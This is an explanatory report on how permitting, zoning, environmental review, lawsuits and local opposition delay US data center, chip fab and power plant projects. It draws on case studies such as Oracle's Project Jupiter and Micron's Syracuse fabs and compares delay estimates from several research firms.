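# Permitting, land use and political resistance as delays to the AI buildout

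## What approvals does a project need, and when do they set its finishing date?

Large AI models run in data centers, which house computer chips and the cooling and electrical equipment they need. The chips are made in fabrication plants, or fabs, and much of the electricity will have to come from power plants that do not exist yet. To build any of these, a company needs permission to use and clear the land, emit exhaust, draw water and connect to the grid. In the United States, separate local, state and federal offices grant these permissions. A project's approval lag is the time it spends waiting for them, as distinct from the time it spends waiting for equipment, money or labor.

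Developers have announced about 300 gigawatts of US data center capacity for 2027 to 2030, according to the consultancy Rystad Energy's November forecast, *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The firm expects 121 gigawatts of that to come online. Permits don't necessarily explain the gap, because a project waits for several things at once, and removing one wait often leaves the finishing date unchanged.

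### From land purchase to operation

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center campus of several hundred megawatts on farmland outside an American town. It buys the land, or an option on it, and goes to the city or county about zoning, the local code that sets which land uses are allowed where.

The approvals a project needs depend on what the local zoning code already allows. If the code lists data centers as a permitted use on that land, and the plans meet its written standards for things like height and distance from houses, the local government must approve them, which is called by-right approval. All other approvals are discretionary, meaning that a board or an elected council can refuse them or attach conditions. The developer may need a rezoning, which moves the land into a different category; a special-use permit (called a conditional-use permit in many places), for uses that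 the code allows only case by case; or a variance, which excuses a project from a particular rule if the applicant can show hardship. AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*, an advocacy guide for localities that want to restrict data centers, describes by-right approval as the current practice in many jurisdictions and urges them to replace it with conditional-use permits.

Approval takes a fairly predictable time where zoning already allows data centers by right, but a rezoning requires a vote that the developer may lose. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that the city council of San Marcos, Texas, voted 5–2 against rezoning about 200 acres for a $1.5 billion campus. In Atlanta, the city will not consider a rejected application again for 24 months, according to the AI Now Institute. A city can also withdraw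 by-right status, as New Brunswick, New Jersey, did when it removed data centers from the permitted uses in one redevelopment plan before any developer had filed a proposal.

A project may next need environmental review, though many private campuses on private land do not need federal review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) applies to federal agencies, so it affects a private project only if the project needs a federal permit, uses federal land or receives federal money. Some states, including California, have their own review laws that cover state and local decisions.

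Developers also need permits to disturb the ground. A developer that wants to fill federally protected wetlands or streams needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and that permit can trigger a NEPA review. The state environmental agency usually regulates muddy runoff from building sites, and it covers most sites under a standard stormwater permit. Filing for this permit is routine, but developers can't start clearing land until they are covered. Rystad Energy notes that some Texas developers now have reason to file for stormwater coverage before they need it, so that they can clear land ahead of a possible halt to permits.

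The state, or in some places a regional air district, issues the air permit. A campus that draws on the grid needs one for its backup diesel generators, while one with its own gas turbines needs a permit for a working power plant and faces a much heavier review if yearly emissions pass the legal threshold for a major source. A campus gets its water from the local utility under a contract, or from a well or river under rights that state law governs. The city or county issues building permits and, once the halls are finished, the certificate that lets people occupy them.

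Developers usually arrange a grid connection while they seek the other approvals. The utility, together with the regional grid operator in much of the country, studies whether the network can carry the new load and what upgrades it needs. State regulators oversee the terms, and a new power line may need its own permits. Because the wait for the grid includes engineering, equipment and construction as well as approvals, it is hard to classify when measuring permitting delay.

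A fab goes through the same sequence of approvals as a data center, but its air permit must cover production gases and solvents as well as any generators. It also needs far more water, at much higher purity, and permission to discharge wastewater. A federal subsidy can trigger a NEPA review that an unsubsidized data center would not face. The decisive approval for a power plant often comes from the state or federal government rather than the town. Many states require a siting board or utility commission to certify large plants, and a reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A plant that sells to the grid must also join the connection queue for generators, which is separate from the one for large customers.

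### The critical path

Developers pursue most of these steps in parallel, so the sum of their lengths is a poor guide to when a campus will open. The opening date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before, and moves forward only if that chain gets shorter.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a campus needs 12 months for site approval and then 18 months for construction, or 30 months in total. It also needs gas turbines, which take 36 months to arrive, and a grid connection, which takes 48. All three timelines start on the same day, the campus can open only when all three are complete, and installing the turbines takes no extra time.

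| Case | Site approval and construction | Turbines | Grid | Campus finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30 | 36 | 48 | month 48 |
| No site approval needed | 18 | 36 | 48 | month 48 |
| Grid wait halved | 30 | 36 | 24 | month 36 |
| Grid wait halved, turbines ordered only after site approval | 30 | 48 | 24 | month 48 |

Abolishing site approval would save no time, because the building would be finished sooner but would still have to wait for power. Halving the grid wait would save 12 months rather than 24, because the project would still have to wait until month 36 for its turbines.

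The last row matters most for judging permits in practice. If the developer's lenders will not pay for turbines until the council has voted, the 12 months of site approval come before the 36 months of delivery, and a permit that would otherwise not have affected the finishing date now delays it by a full year. Developers do have good reasons to hold orders back. Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*, puts the cost of a year's delay at under $1 million per megawatt before construction, against $8.4 million to $14.7 million once the computing hardware has arrived and the site is still without power. A developer who is unsure of its permits will therefore want to buy late, at least for the chips, even though the wait for delivery then starts only after the wait for approval ends.

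Real waits vary widely around the invented ones. Goldman Sachs says a data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits. The transformers that connect a generator to the grid take more than three years on average, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports grid waits of 7 to 10 years in multiple metropolitan areas and says that getting from land purchase to delivery can take more than four years. On these figures, a year of zoning would often fit within the wait for power.

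Many developers have responded by generating their own power, which gets them out of the grid queue but requires a different set of approvals. One example is Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico whose main tenant is the software company Oracle. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced it through the agencies' files. In November 2025 the state environment department received air-permit applications for two gas-turbine plants. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, it ordered a hearing and moved its target date from April to July. Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied for fuel cells, which emit far less. This dealt with the air permit but did not help the finishing date, because fuel cells also run on gas, which required a new pipeline. The State Land Office had already refused the pipeline a route across state land. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission,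 which licenses interstate pipelines, then objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in May the commission opened a full review in place of the fast-track one.

SemiAnalysis has moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029. Later reporting suggests a shorter delay. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* says the pipeline has slipped by nearly six months, to February 2027. It also reports that Oracle sent a notice seeking to defer rent if the campus misses its 2028 opening; Oracle replied that such notices are common and do not establish a delay. Whichever date proves right, the approval that came to limit the schedule was for a pipeline, and a list of the campus's own permits would not have included it.

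### A delay to each project, or a cap on all of them

For an industry, the number of projects the authorities can approve in a year matters as well as how long each project waits.

Suppose that 100 projects apply each year and a new rule makes each one wait 12 months longer. Completions dip for a year and then return to 100 annually, each a year late. If instead the agency has a throughput cap because its staff can decide only 60 applications a year, the backlog grows by 40 every year and each new applicant waits longer than the last. The difference matters more the faster an industry expands. If capacity would otherwise double every year, a one-year delay halves the capacity built by any given date, but capacity keeps doubling. Under a cap, capacity can't keep doubling, however much money and labor the developers have.

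A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or deciding applications, which caps approvals at zero while it lasts. Texas had two in 2026. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data center permits in September and resumed its reviews on November 17. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new large data center connections in August and in late November was still waiting for an audit report due by December 10. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from January 19, 2027.

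Rystad Energy estimates that if the new permit pause holds until fresh rules take effect in September 2027, about 3 gigawatts will arrive late. Another year of pauses would delay more than 10 gigawatts, leaving the country with about 170 gigawatts installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Even after a long pause, the firm expects most of the missing capacity to be online by the end of 2030. That would require agencies to clear the accumulated applications faster than new ones arrive. Otherwise, permitting would continue to limit new capacity after the pause ends.

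### Why 2026 capacity ran late

Sightline Climate (2026), an energy research firm since renamed Currence, found that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity scheduled for 2026 worldwide was unlikely to come online before the end of the year. This is the most quoted figure on data center delays, though people often repeat it as a US figure.

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) explains how the firm, Sightline, reached its estimate. Sightline was tracking 777 projects of more than 50 megawatts. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts of that was under construction in February. The other 11 gigawatts showed no visible progress, and a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. In 2025, 26 percent of expected capacity had slipped and another 10 percent of projects had pushed back their dates. Given that record, Wang wrote, a delay to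 30 to 50 percent of the 2026 capacity "wouldn't be surprising." The range is thus a judgment based on the previous year's delays. It also looks low against the construction count, since nearly 70 percent of the 2026 capacity showed no visible progress in February, and on the firm's own build times hardly any of that could have opened by December.

One explanation is that the count missed construction that was under way. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue this from satellite images, which they say show that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts in progress. SemiAnalysis sells a rival forecast, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its other complaint, about how Sightline defines lateness, is fair. Sightline measured lateness against the dates developers had announced, many of which SemiAnalysis had never believed. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own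 forecast of North American capacity for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1 percent for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for rented sites. Projects can therefore miss their announced dates without falling behind SemiAnalysis's forecast.

Some of these delays are also normal. Goldman Sachs finds that historically about 72 percent of data centers due within the following four quarters opened on time, and it expects about 60 percent of capacity to do so over the next year. If more than a quarter of projects run late in normal times, much of the delay in Sightline's range would be expected even without causes specific to 2026.

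Sightline's published figures don't show how much of the lateness came from permits. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026) attributes the expected delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but gives no share for each. Wang told the outlet that community resistance had become "a true material driver of attrition", though the firm had counted only nine cancellations by then. Goldman Sachs does rank the causes, and puts shortages of supplies and labor first. SemiAnalysis sorts delays into unrealistic announcements, overoptimistic construction schedules, and permit or opposition trouble at well-funded projects. It considers the last kind rare but damaging, and doesn't estimate how many gigawatts each kind affects. Its main example of a bad schedule is a New Jersey data center whose first 50 megawatts were supposed to take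 4 months but took 10 or 11, because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical work was slow.

Rystad Energy's forecast for the years after 2026 most clearly separates permitting delays from construction delays. Of the planned capacity that the firm expects to be built, 16 percent still needs approval. Slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than permit pauses do. Permits therefore look like a secondary cause of delay for projects already likely to go ahead. However, the firm had already excluded well over half of the announced pipeline, which would include most of the projects that would fail for lack of a permit.

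Counting refusals doesn't reliably measure lost capacity either. Goldman Sachs and Latitude Media both describe developers who file for several sites at once and build where they get approvals and power first. If one county refuses such a developer and another approves, the first project is recorded as canceled, but the country may have lost no capacity.

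## How much time does environmental review add in the United States?

NEPA adds no time for the many private campuses that need no federal review. When the law requires its fullest form of review, federal agencies have recently taken a median of about two and a half years to go from announcing the study to making a decision. A few reviews last more than a decade. State reviews can also take time, and opponents can sue over federal or state reviews.

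### How NEPA works

NEPA covers "major federal actions", such as letting a private project use federal land, funding it or granting it a permit. All permits under the Clean Air Act are exempt, according to E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*, so a developer can put a large gas plant beside a data center without its emissions triggering NEPA. Solar developers are in much the same position as data center developers. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) notes that about 95 percent of installed US solar capacity is on private land and that most solar projects never need a NEPA decision.

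When NEPA applies, the agency chooses among three levels of review. A categorical exclusion takes days or weeks and covers classes of action that the agency has already found normally harmless. An environmental assessment is a shorter study for actions that probably have no significant effects, or whose effects are unclear. It ends either in a "finding of no significant impact", which closes the review, or in a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), which is the full study.

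For an EIS, the agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public and other agencies what it should examine. Normally, it then publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives (including not building it), takes comments on the draft, and answers them in a final EIS. Finally, it issues a record of decision, which explains what it has approved and why. The White House withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations in 2025, and Zapatka and Landau report that agencies have recently cut back their requirements for taking public input.

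NEPA requires an agency to study a project's environmental harm but doesn't forbid it to approve a harmful project. The law gives nobody a right to sue, so opponents sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets federal courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". The judge decides whether the agency studied the effects reasonably and explained its decision. If it did not, the judge sends the decision back for more work and may void the approval in the meantime. A suit does not by itself stop construction, but lenders may withhold funding until it ends.

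### How long the reviews take

Zapatka and Landau analyzed about 32,000 federal reviews of energy-related actions and found that 91 percent were categorical exclusions. But that figure counts every decision equally, and many of the exclusions covered research funding or administrative tasks that involved no construction. Larger projects tend to get more extensive reviews. For low-carbon technologies, which in this study include power lines and nuclear plants, the median environmental assessment took 10 months and the median environmental impact statement took 33 months.

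The standard figures for all kinds of projects come from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The report covers 1,903 environmental impact statements (EISs) and measures the time to both the final EIS and the record of decision.

| Period | Notice to final EIS, median | Notice to decision, median | Notice to decision, mean |
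|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2021–2024 | 2.4 years | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of reviews take far longer than the rest. Agencies finished 542 statements within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. Between the two periods, the median time to a decision fell by nearly 30 percent and the mean by only about 16 percent, so the typical review has sped up more than the slowest ones have. A developer's lender has reason to care about the slowest reviews, since nobody can be sure at the outset whether a project will get one.

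Much of the political argument still relies on an older, higher average. ACEC's *Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a lobbying paper from the engineering companies' trade association, says the average EIS "now exceeds 4.5 years". The Council on Environmental Quality's mean was 4.5 years for 2010 to 2018 and has since fallen.

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 limits an EIS to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages if the proposal is extraordinarily complex, and an environmental assessment to one year and 75 pages. Agencies can extend the deadlines but must report the ones they miss to Congress each year. According to Zapatka and Landau, the median energy-related EIS, excluding appendices, fell from 260 pages before the law to 212 after it, though 35 percent of the later ones exceeded 300 pages.

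The effect on time is less clear. The median time to a final EIS fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 in 2024, but it had already reached 2.5 by 2021, two years before Congress set a two-year deadline. The 2024 figure also provides little evidence about the deadline's effect, because it includes reviews that began after the law passed in June 2023 only if they took less than 19 months. The council itself said it was too early to credit the deadline. The two years also start at the notice of intent, so time spent on any studies a developer commissions before then isn't counted.

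### Lawsuits, and what the Supreme Court changed

Opponents sued before construction over 28 percent of the major energy and transport projects that completed a federal EIS between 2010 and 2018. The rate was 31 percent for transmission lines, 50 percent for pipelines and nearly two-thirds for solar plants. Almost nine in ten of these suits included a NEPA claim.

Agencies win most of the NEPA cases that reach the appeals courts. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* counts 32 appeals decisions in 2025, against an average of 23 a year since 2006. Of the 31 in which the majority ruled on NEPA, agencies won 22 outright, lost 3 and split 6. Litigation can still delay a project for years even when the agency eventually wins. In December 2021 the federal Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court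 threw out the approval in 2023, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025, about three and a half years after the board's decision.

That case was *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The appeals court had faulted the board for not studying the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed 8–0, though only five justices joined the main opinion. According to Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, the justices held that courts owe agencies "substantial" deference on what a review covers and in how much detail, and that an agency need not analyze the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or that it does not control. The Court also said that a judge does not always have to void an approval while the agency fixes a flawed review, as Perkins Coie's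 *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains.

Lower courts have followed the *Seven County* ruling. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, find that judges have repeatedly stressed deference to agencies and have extended the ruling from impact statements to the shorter assessments. By Danko and colleagues' count, agencies won 11 of the 12 NEPA appeals decided after the ruling in 2025 and split the other, compared with 11 outright wins in the 19 decided earlier that year. Part of the change could come from the mix of cases, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) won all eight of its cases that year, four of them after the ruling. Excluding FERC, agencies still went from winning 7 of 15 cases to winning 7 of 8, though these numbers are small.

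In one of the later cases, the Sierra Club argued that when FERC approved a gas pipeline, it should have treated the gas-fired plant at the end of the pipeline as part of the same action. The court rejected the argument because FERC has no authority over the plant. By the same reasoning, FERC probably doesn't have to study a data center when it reviews the pipeline that supplies it. That should make reviews like the one for Project Jupiter's pipeline narrower and easier to defend, even if they still take months.

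Agencies still lose some NEPA suits. In 2026 a federal judge in Oregon found that the Bureau of Land Management had broken NEPA by changing key definitions in a grazing plan without discussing the changes or taking proper comment on them. But he left the plan in force and ordered the bureau to reopen comments and explain itself better, according to Merrill, in *Judge blocks livestock grazing in Oregon’s sage grouse research areas*. Judges could already do this before *Seven County*. In three appeals decided in early 2025, the main issue was how to remedy an agency's error, and the courts left the underlying action in force each time. If the practice spreads, a lost suit will more often mean extra paperwork for the agency and less often mean that the developer loses its permit.

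### State review: California and New York

None of this binds state courts applying state law. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) covers discretionary approvals by state agencies, cities and counties, so it can apply to a private data center that NEPA doesn't cover. Its full study, an environmental impact report, resembles a federal EIS. Unlike NEPA, CEQA also requires officials to avoid or reduce significant harm where feasible. Approvals that leave officials no discretion are exempt, so developers have a reason to design projects that need only such approvals.

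KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026) describes a planned complex of nearly a million square feet in California's far south. The developer, Sebastian Rucci, said he had designed it to be exempt from environmental review. In April 2026 the county supervisors agreed and approved a merger of land parcels that cleared the way for the project. The neighboring city of Imperial and the Sierra Club sued. In September a judge ruled that the county should first have reviewed the whole project, including its gas generators, substation and a giant battery system beside a residential neighborhood.

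A lawyer for the city says the county must now start again, and Rucci has said he will seek a new trial and then appeal. Skipping the review has so far delayed him by five months, since April, and the review is still to come. He would have saved all of that time if the exemption had held, so the attempt may have been a reasonable risk.

New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA) works similarly. A state or local body with discretion over a project leads the review, decides whether the effects could be significant and, if so, requires an environmental impact statement (EIS). Before approving the project, the agencies must find that it avoids or minimizes harm as far as practicable. Opponents sue in state court, usually within a few months of the decision.

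### Micron's fabs near Syracuse

Micron, an American maker of memory chips, plans four fabs in the town of Clay, outside Syracuse, at a cost of $100 billion. The project needed federal review under NEPA because Micron was to receive a subsidy under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip factories, and because the site contains wetlands, which required a permit from the Army Corps. It needed state review under SEQRA because it also required state and county decisions. The U.S. Department of Commerce and the county's industrial development agency jointly led one study for both laws, the *Draft Environmental Impact Statement for Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project*, which saved Micron from doing two in sequence. Exempting the subsidy from NEPA, as Congress did for some chip projects in 2024, would not have ended the review, because the wetlands permit and SEQRA would still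 have required it.

Micron announced the project in October 2022 and planned to start construction in 2024. State officials released the draft EIS in June 2025 after two and a half years of review, according to *Micron’s $100 Billion New York investment moves forward with key environmental milestone* (2025). The public had 47 days to comment. The county agency accepted the final EIS on November 7, 2025, and the Commerce Department signed its record of decision on December 16, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. Micron broke ground a month later. The federal decision came a little over three years after the announcement.

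The final EIS also contained a new construction schedule. According to the Central New York Business Journal, work on the first fab had been due to run from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2028, and would now run from the second quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2030. The finish moved back by nine quarters, two from the later start and seven from a longer build. Micron attributed the delay to the time that new American fabs have generally taken to construct. The company was also shifting its priorities. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that it had brought forward a second fab in Idaho and reallocated some of its CHIPS money.

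So review was a minor cause of that delay. It appears to have mattered more to the delay from the original 2024 start date. Micron had said it would begin preparing the ground "once permitting enables us to do so" (WRVO, 2025), which suggests that review was on the project's critical path at that stage. We can't attribute all the lost time to review, because nobody outside the company knows whether Micron would have been ready to build in 2024. But clearing the site is the first step in building a fab, which takes more than four years, and a month lost at that step is hard to recover later.

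Lawsuits have not delayed the Micron project so far. In the week of the groundbreaking, a labor-backed advocacy group and a group of residents sued over the review. The petition from Jobs to Move America (2026) asked a state court to void the permits and approvals that relied on the EIS. The groups filed a second suit on July 31, 2026. They say the state issued a permit without knowing which pollutants the plant would discharge (WRVO, *Lawsuit aims to force Micron to add more environmental protections*, 2026). According to the same report, construction was several months ahead of schedule.

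A judge heard the first case on August 25 and gave no date for a ruling. According to WRVO's *Micron project neighbors ask judge for new environmental review* (2026), the residents' lawyer said that officials had rushed, allowing only two days more than the legal minimum for comments on a document of over 2,000 pages. The county's lawyer answered that a review of more than two years was not rushed, and the defendants also argued that the project was too far along to turn back. If a judge accepts that last argument, starting construction quickly gives a developer some protection from the suit as well as saving time.

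### Is the review itself the cause of delay?

Defenders of NEPA argue that environmental review is rarely the main reason a project runs late. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports strong regulation, makes this argument and cites a 2011 report by the Congressional Research Service. That report found that little data existed to show a significant effect, which is weaker than finding no effect. Zapatka and Landau, whose study comes from a group that campaigns for clean energy, list financing, supply chains, agency staffing and local acceptance as overlooked causes of delay, but they say their data do not test whether NEPA delayed anything.

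The official durations overstate the time agencies spend studying. The Council on Environmental Quality counts from start to finish without subtracting pauses, some of which occur because the developer changed its plans or ran short of money. Agencies also wait after the study is done. The old regulations required at least 30 days between a final environmental impact statement and a decision, but the median gap was 2.8 months, which the council took as a sign that something other than the review was delaying decisions.

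But part of the time does seem to come from the analysis. Agencies can write one broad study of a region or program, then "tier" later reviews to it, studying only what is new about each project. In Zapatka and Landau's data, a tiered EIS took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for a standard one. The samples are small, the figures exclude the time spent on the broad study, and agencies may choose easier projects for tiering. Even so, a 16-month gap would be hard to explain if the analysis took hardly any time.

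The benefits of review are harder to quantify. In Imperial County, a judge saw mounting evidence of possible significant harm from equipment that officials had never examined, although the law required them to do so before approving the complex. Micron's EIS includes plans to compensate for damage to streams and wetlands at half a dozen sites. The Clean Water Act would probably have required much of that anyway, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit is due to the review.

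A careful review may also save time later by reducing the risk of losing in court. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, reported that agencies that spent longer preparing NEPA documents tended to win more often in court, and that opponents were 1.4 times as likely to sue agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service. The pace of review may not explain these differences, because logging plans and highways attract different opponents. *Seven County* has also weakened the argument for longer reviews, at least in federal court, because agencies have less need to guard against lawsuits with longer documents when judges defer to them.

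Of the explanations for slow reviews, staffing matters most for a fast buildout. Earlier work by the Clean Air Task Force, which published Zapatka and Landau's study, found that agencies' lack of staff and poor coordination lengthened the permitting of power lines. The new study found that the work is concentrated in a few departments. Interior shares reviews with 12 other departments, and most of the rest connect mainly through Interior, Defense or Energy. If a few offices with too few specialists limit how many reviews can be finished, a surge of applications will lengthen everyone's wait. Shorter documents would help somewhat, but statutory deadlines alone would not, because they add no staff.

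## How do residents and local governments stop data centers?

Local governments can use land-use law to refuse a data center. If a county board declines to rezone a site, that usually ends the project there. Federal environmental review under NEPA can delay a project for years, but it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse it. Even a supportive White House has limited control over local refusals, because local authorities make most of the permitting decisions, according to *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centers.

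### From a refused rezoning to a withdrawn plan

A developer that needs a rezoning normally goes first to an appointed planning or zoning commission, which advises, and then to the elected council or county board, which decides, so an early refusal is often not final. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission denied a conditional-use permit in March 2024, but the developer appealed to the council and won in August.

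Courts generally treat a rezoning as a legislative act and uphold a council's refusal if it had a reasonable basis. They review the refusal of a special-use permit more closely, because the board is supposed to apply the criteria in the zoning code to the evidence it heard. A board that refuses such a permit only because many residents came to object may lose in court.

Where the zoning code allows data centers by right, local officials don't vote on individual projects, so opponents try to change the code. Peculiar, Missouri, moved to strike data centers from its zoning ordinance in October 2024, which ended a proposed $1.5 billion project. A proposal in Virginia, the country's largest data center market, would end by-right approval for data centers without banning them.

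Rewriting a code takes months, so local governments use moratoria to keep developers from filing under the old rules in the meantime. Charlotte, North Carolina, stopped accepting data center applications on June 8, 2026, but approved projects and adopted rezonings can go ahead, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Moratoria often end up longer than first planned. Larimer County, Colorado, adopted one on January 27 and within two weeks had extended it to August 25 (Larimer County, 2026). The council in nearby Brighton considered 180 days but backed a full year, according to CBS News' *Colorado city council backs year-long data center moratorium after proposed project withdrawn*.

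A moratorium by itself only delays projects, and the rules that follow determine whether developers come back. After a 180-day pause, Aurora, Illinois, allowed data centers again under stricter standards, according to the city's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026). In Howell Township, Michigan, an unnamed Fortune 100 company withdrew its request to rezone about 1,000 acres, saying it wanted to honor the township's six-month moratorium. The township treasurer expected the company to apply again afterwards, according to CBS News' *Developer withdraws rezoning application for proposed data center in Howell Township*.

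Voters can also intervene directly. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a 1.3-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI is under construction, voters decided by two to one to require voter approval before the city grants tax incentives to large projects. Business groups have challenged the referendum in court, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S.* More often, voters remove officials who backed a project. Residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in 2023, and the new board canceled the data center they had supported. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon campus in December 2023. Early the next year, a newly elected board voted to renegotiate the deal, then to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land.

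Opponents can sue after a data center is approved. In Warrenton, Virginia, a residents' group filed three lawsuits over an Amazon data center, and a court order in one of them stalled construction for at least a year. Opponents can also contest the power supply. When Fairfax County, Virginia, gave initial approval to a data center called Plaza 500, its neighbors turned to fighting the substation and transmission lines, which needed approval from a state commission.

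Many developers withdraw before anyone formally refuses them. Of the six projects that Data Center Watch listed as blocked in its first report, developers withdrew four and local authorities stopped two. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes another withdrawal, of a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina. The developer blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, but it had also faced petitions and protests. It is hard to tell how much opposition contributes to such withdrawals, since a company may already want to drop a site with poor access to power.

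### What opponents object to, and what polls find

Residents most often object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of open land. Data Center Watch finds that Republican officials tend to criticize the tax breaks and Democrats the environmental effects, while both worry about the grid. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, 55 percent were Republicans. Most large projects are in Republican states, so this figure doesn't show that Republicans object more readily.

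Complaints about electricity bills have some basis. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. How much of this increase reaches households depends on how state regulators divide the cost of new power lines and plants. Supporters point to jobs and tax revenue, but data centers employ few people once they are running.

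Secrecy makes the disputes worse. In Brighton, officials had been discussing a 155-acre campus since January 2025. A resident learned its size by filing a public-records request after noticing that the city was looking for an expert on data center noise. Some supporters of the industry suspect that outsiders are influencing the opposition. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese money funds national groups that oppose data centers. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence for O'Leary's claim.

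Poll results depend heavily on whether the question is about data centers in general or one nearby. Data Center Watch cited a survey from around early 2025 in which a majority of Americans supported building data centers in general, but most were skeptical of projects in their own communities. By June 2026, seven in ten opposed data centers near their homes in a poll by Heatmap Pro, a data service on energy projects. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that support fell from a majority to 30 percent. Heatmap Pro did find that support had dropped among Americans of all kinds and was lowest among Democrats and young people.

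Polling on nearby projects is a better guide to rezoning decisions than polling on data centers in general, because the people who live closest to the site attend the hearing and vote in council elections. General opinion matters more to state legislators and members of Congress, since most of their voters will never live beside a data center.

### How much have opponents stopped?

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI security firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch advises clients on political risks to large projects and sells its detailed reports, so it has a commercial interest in the subject seeming urgent. Its totals include both blocked and delayed projects.

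| Period | Projects | Announced value | Blocked and delayed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024–March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | not published |
| All of 2025 | "dozens" | $156 billion | not published |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | not published |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | not published |

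A project counts as blocked if the authorities permanently reject it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. It counts as delayed if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review has disrupted its original schedule and the developer is still seeking approval. If the developer revives a blocked project, it then counts as delayed, but a similar proposal at another site nearby counts as a new project.

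These rules matter a great deal in the first report, which names every project. A campus that the developer Tract proposed near Phoenix accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion in blocked projects. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later.

More than half of the delayed group's value is the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which was facing at least three lawsuits. The group also includes a $3 billion campus that Powhatan County, Virginia, deferred in July 2024 and approved that October. The Santa Clara project lost five months and is listed at $79 million, which is what the developer paid for the property. The total includes a project's full announced value whether the project lost a few months or may never be built, and it leaves out the value of projects with no published price.

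The dollar totals also depend on a few very large campuses. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* gives $98 billion for that quarter, which leaves only about $58 billion for the rest of 2025. Yet its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* calls the second half of the year the turning point. (The same page also gives the year's total as $152 billion.) The number of opposition groups is better evidence of a change. It rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. By the end of June 2026 it had reached only 843, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and the number of disrupted projects had fallen by 40 percent from the previous quarter. One quarter isn't enough to show that opposition has peaked.

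Press reports have often treated delays as cancellations. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) says that opponents "blocked or delayed" 75 projects, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* says "successfully blocked". Sightline Climate counted only cancellations and had found nine by February 2026. The public figures don't show how many of the 75 projects have been canceled.

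The figures also don't show how many projects would have opened on time without the opposition, since a campus delayed five months by the council may have to wait longer than that for a grid connection anyway. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays only on opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

### Aurora, Colorado

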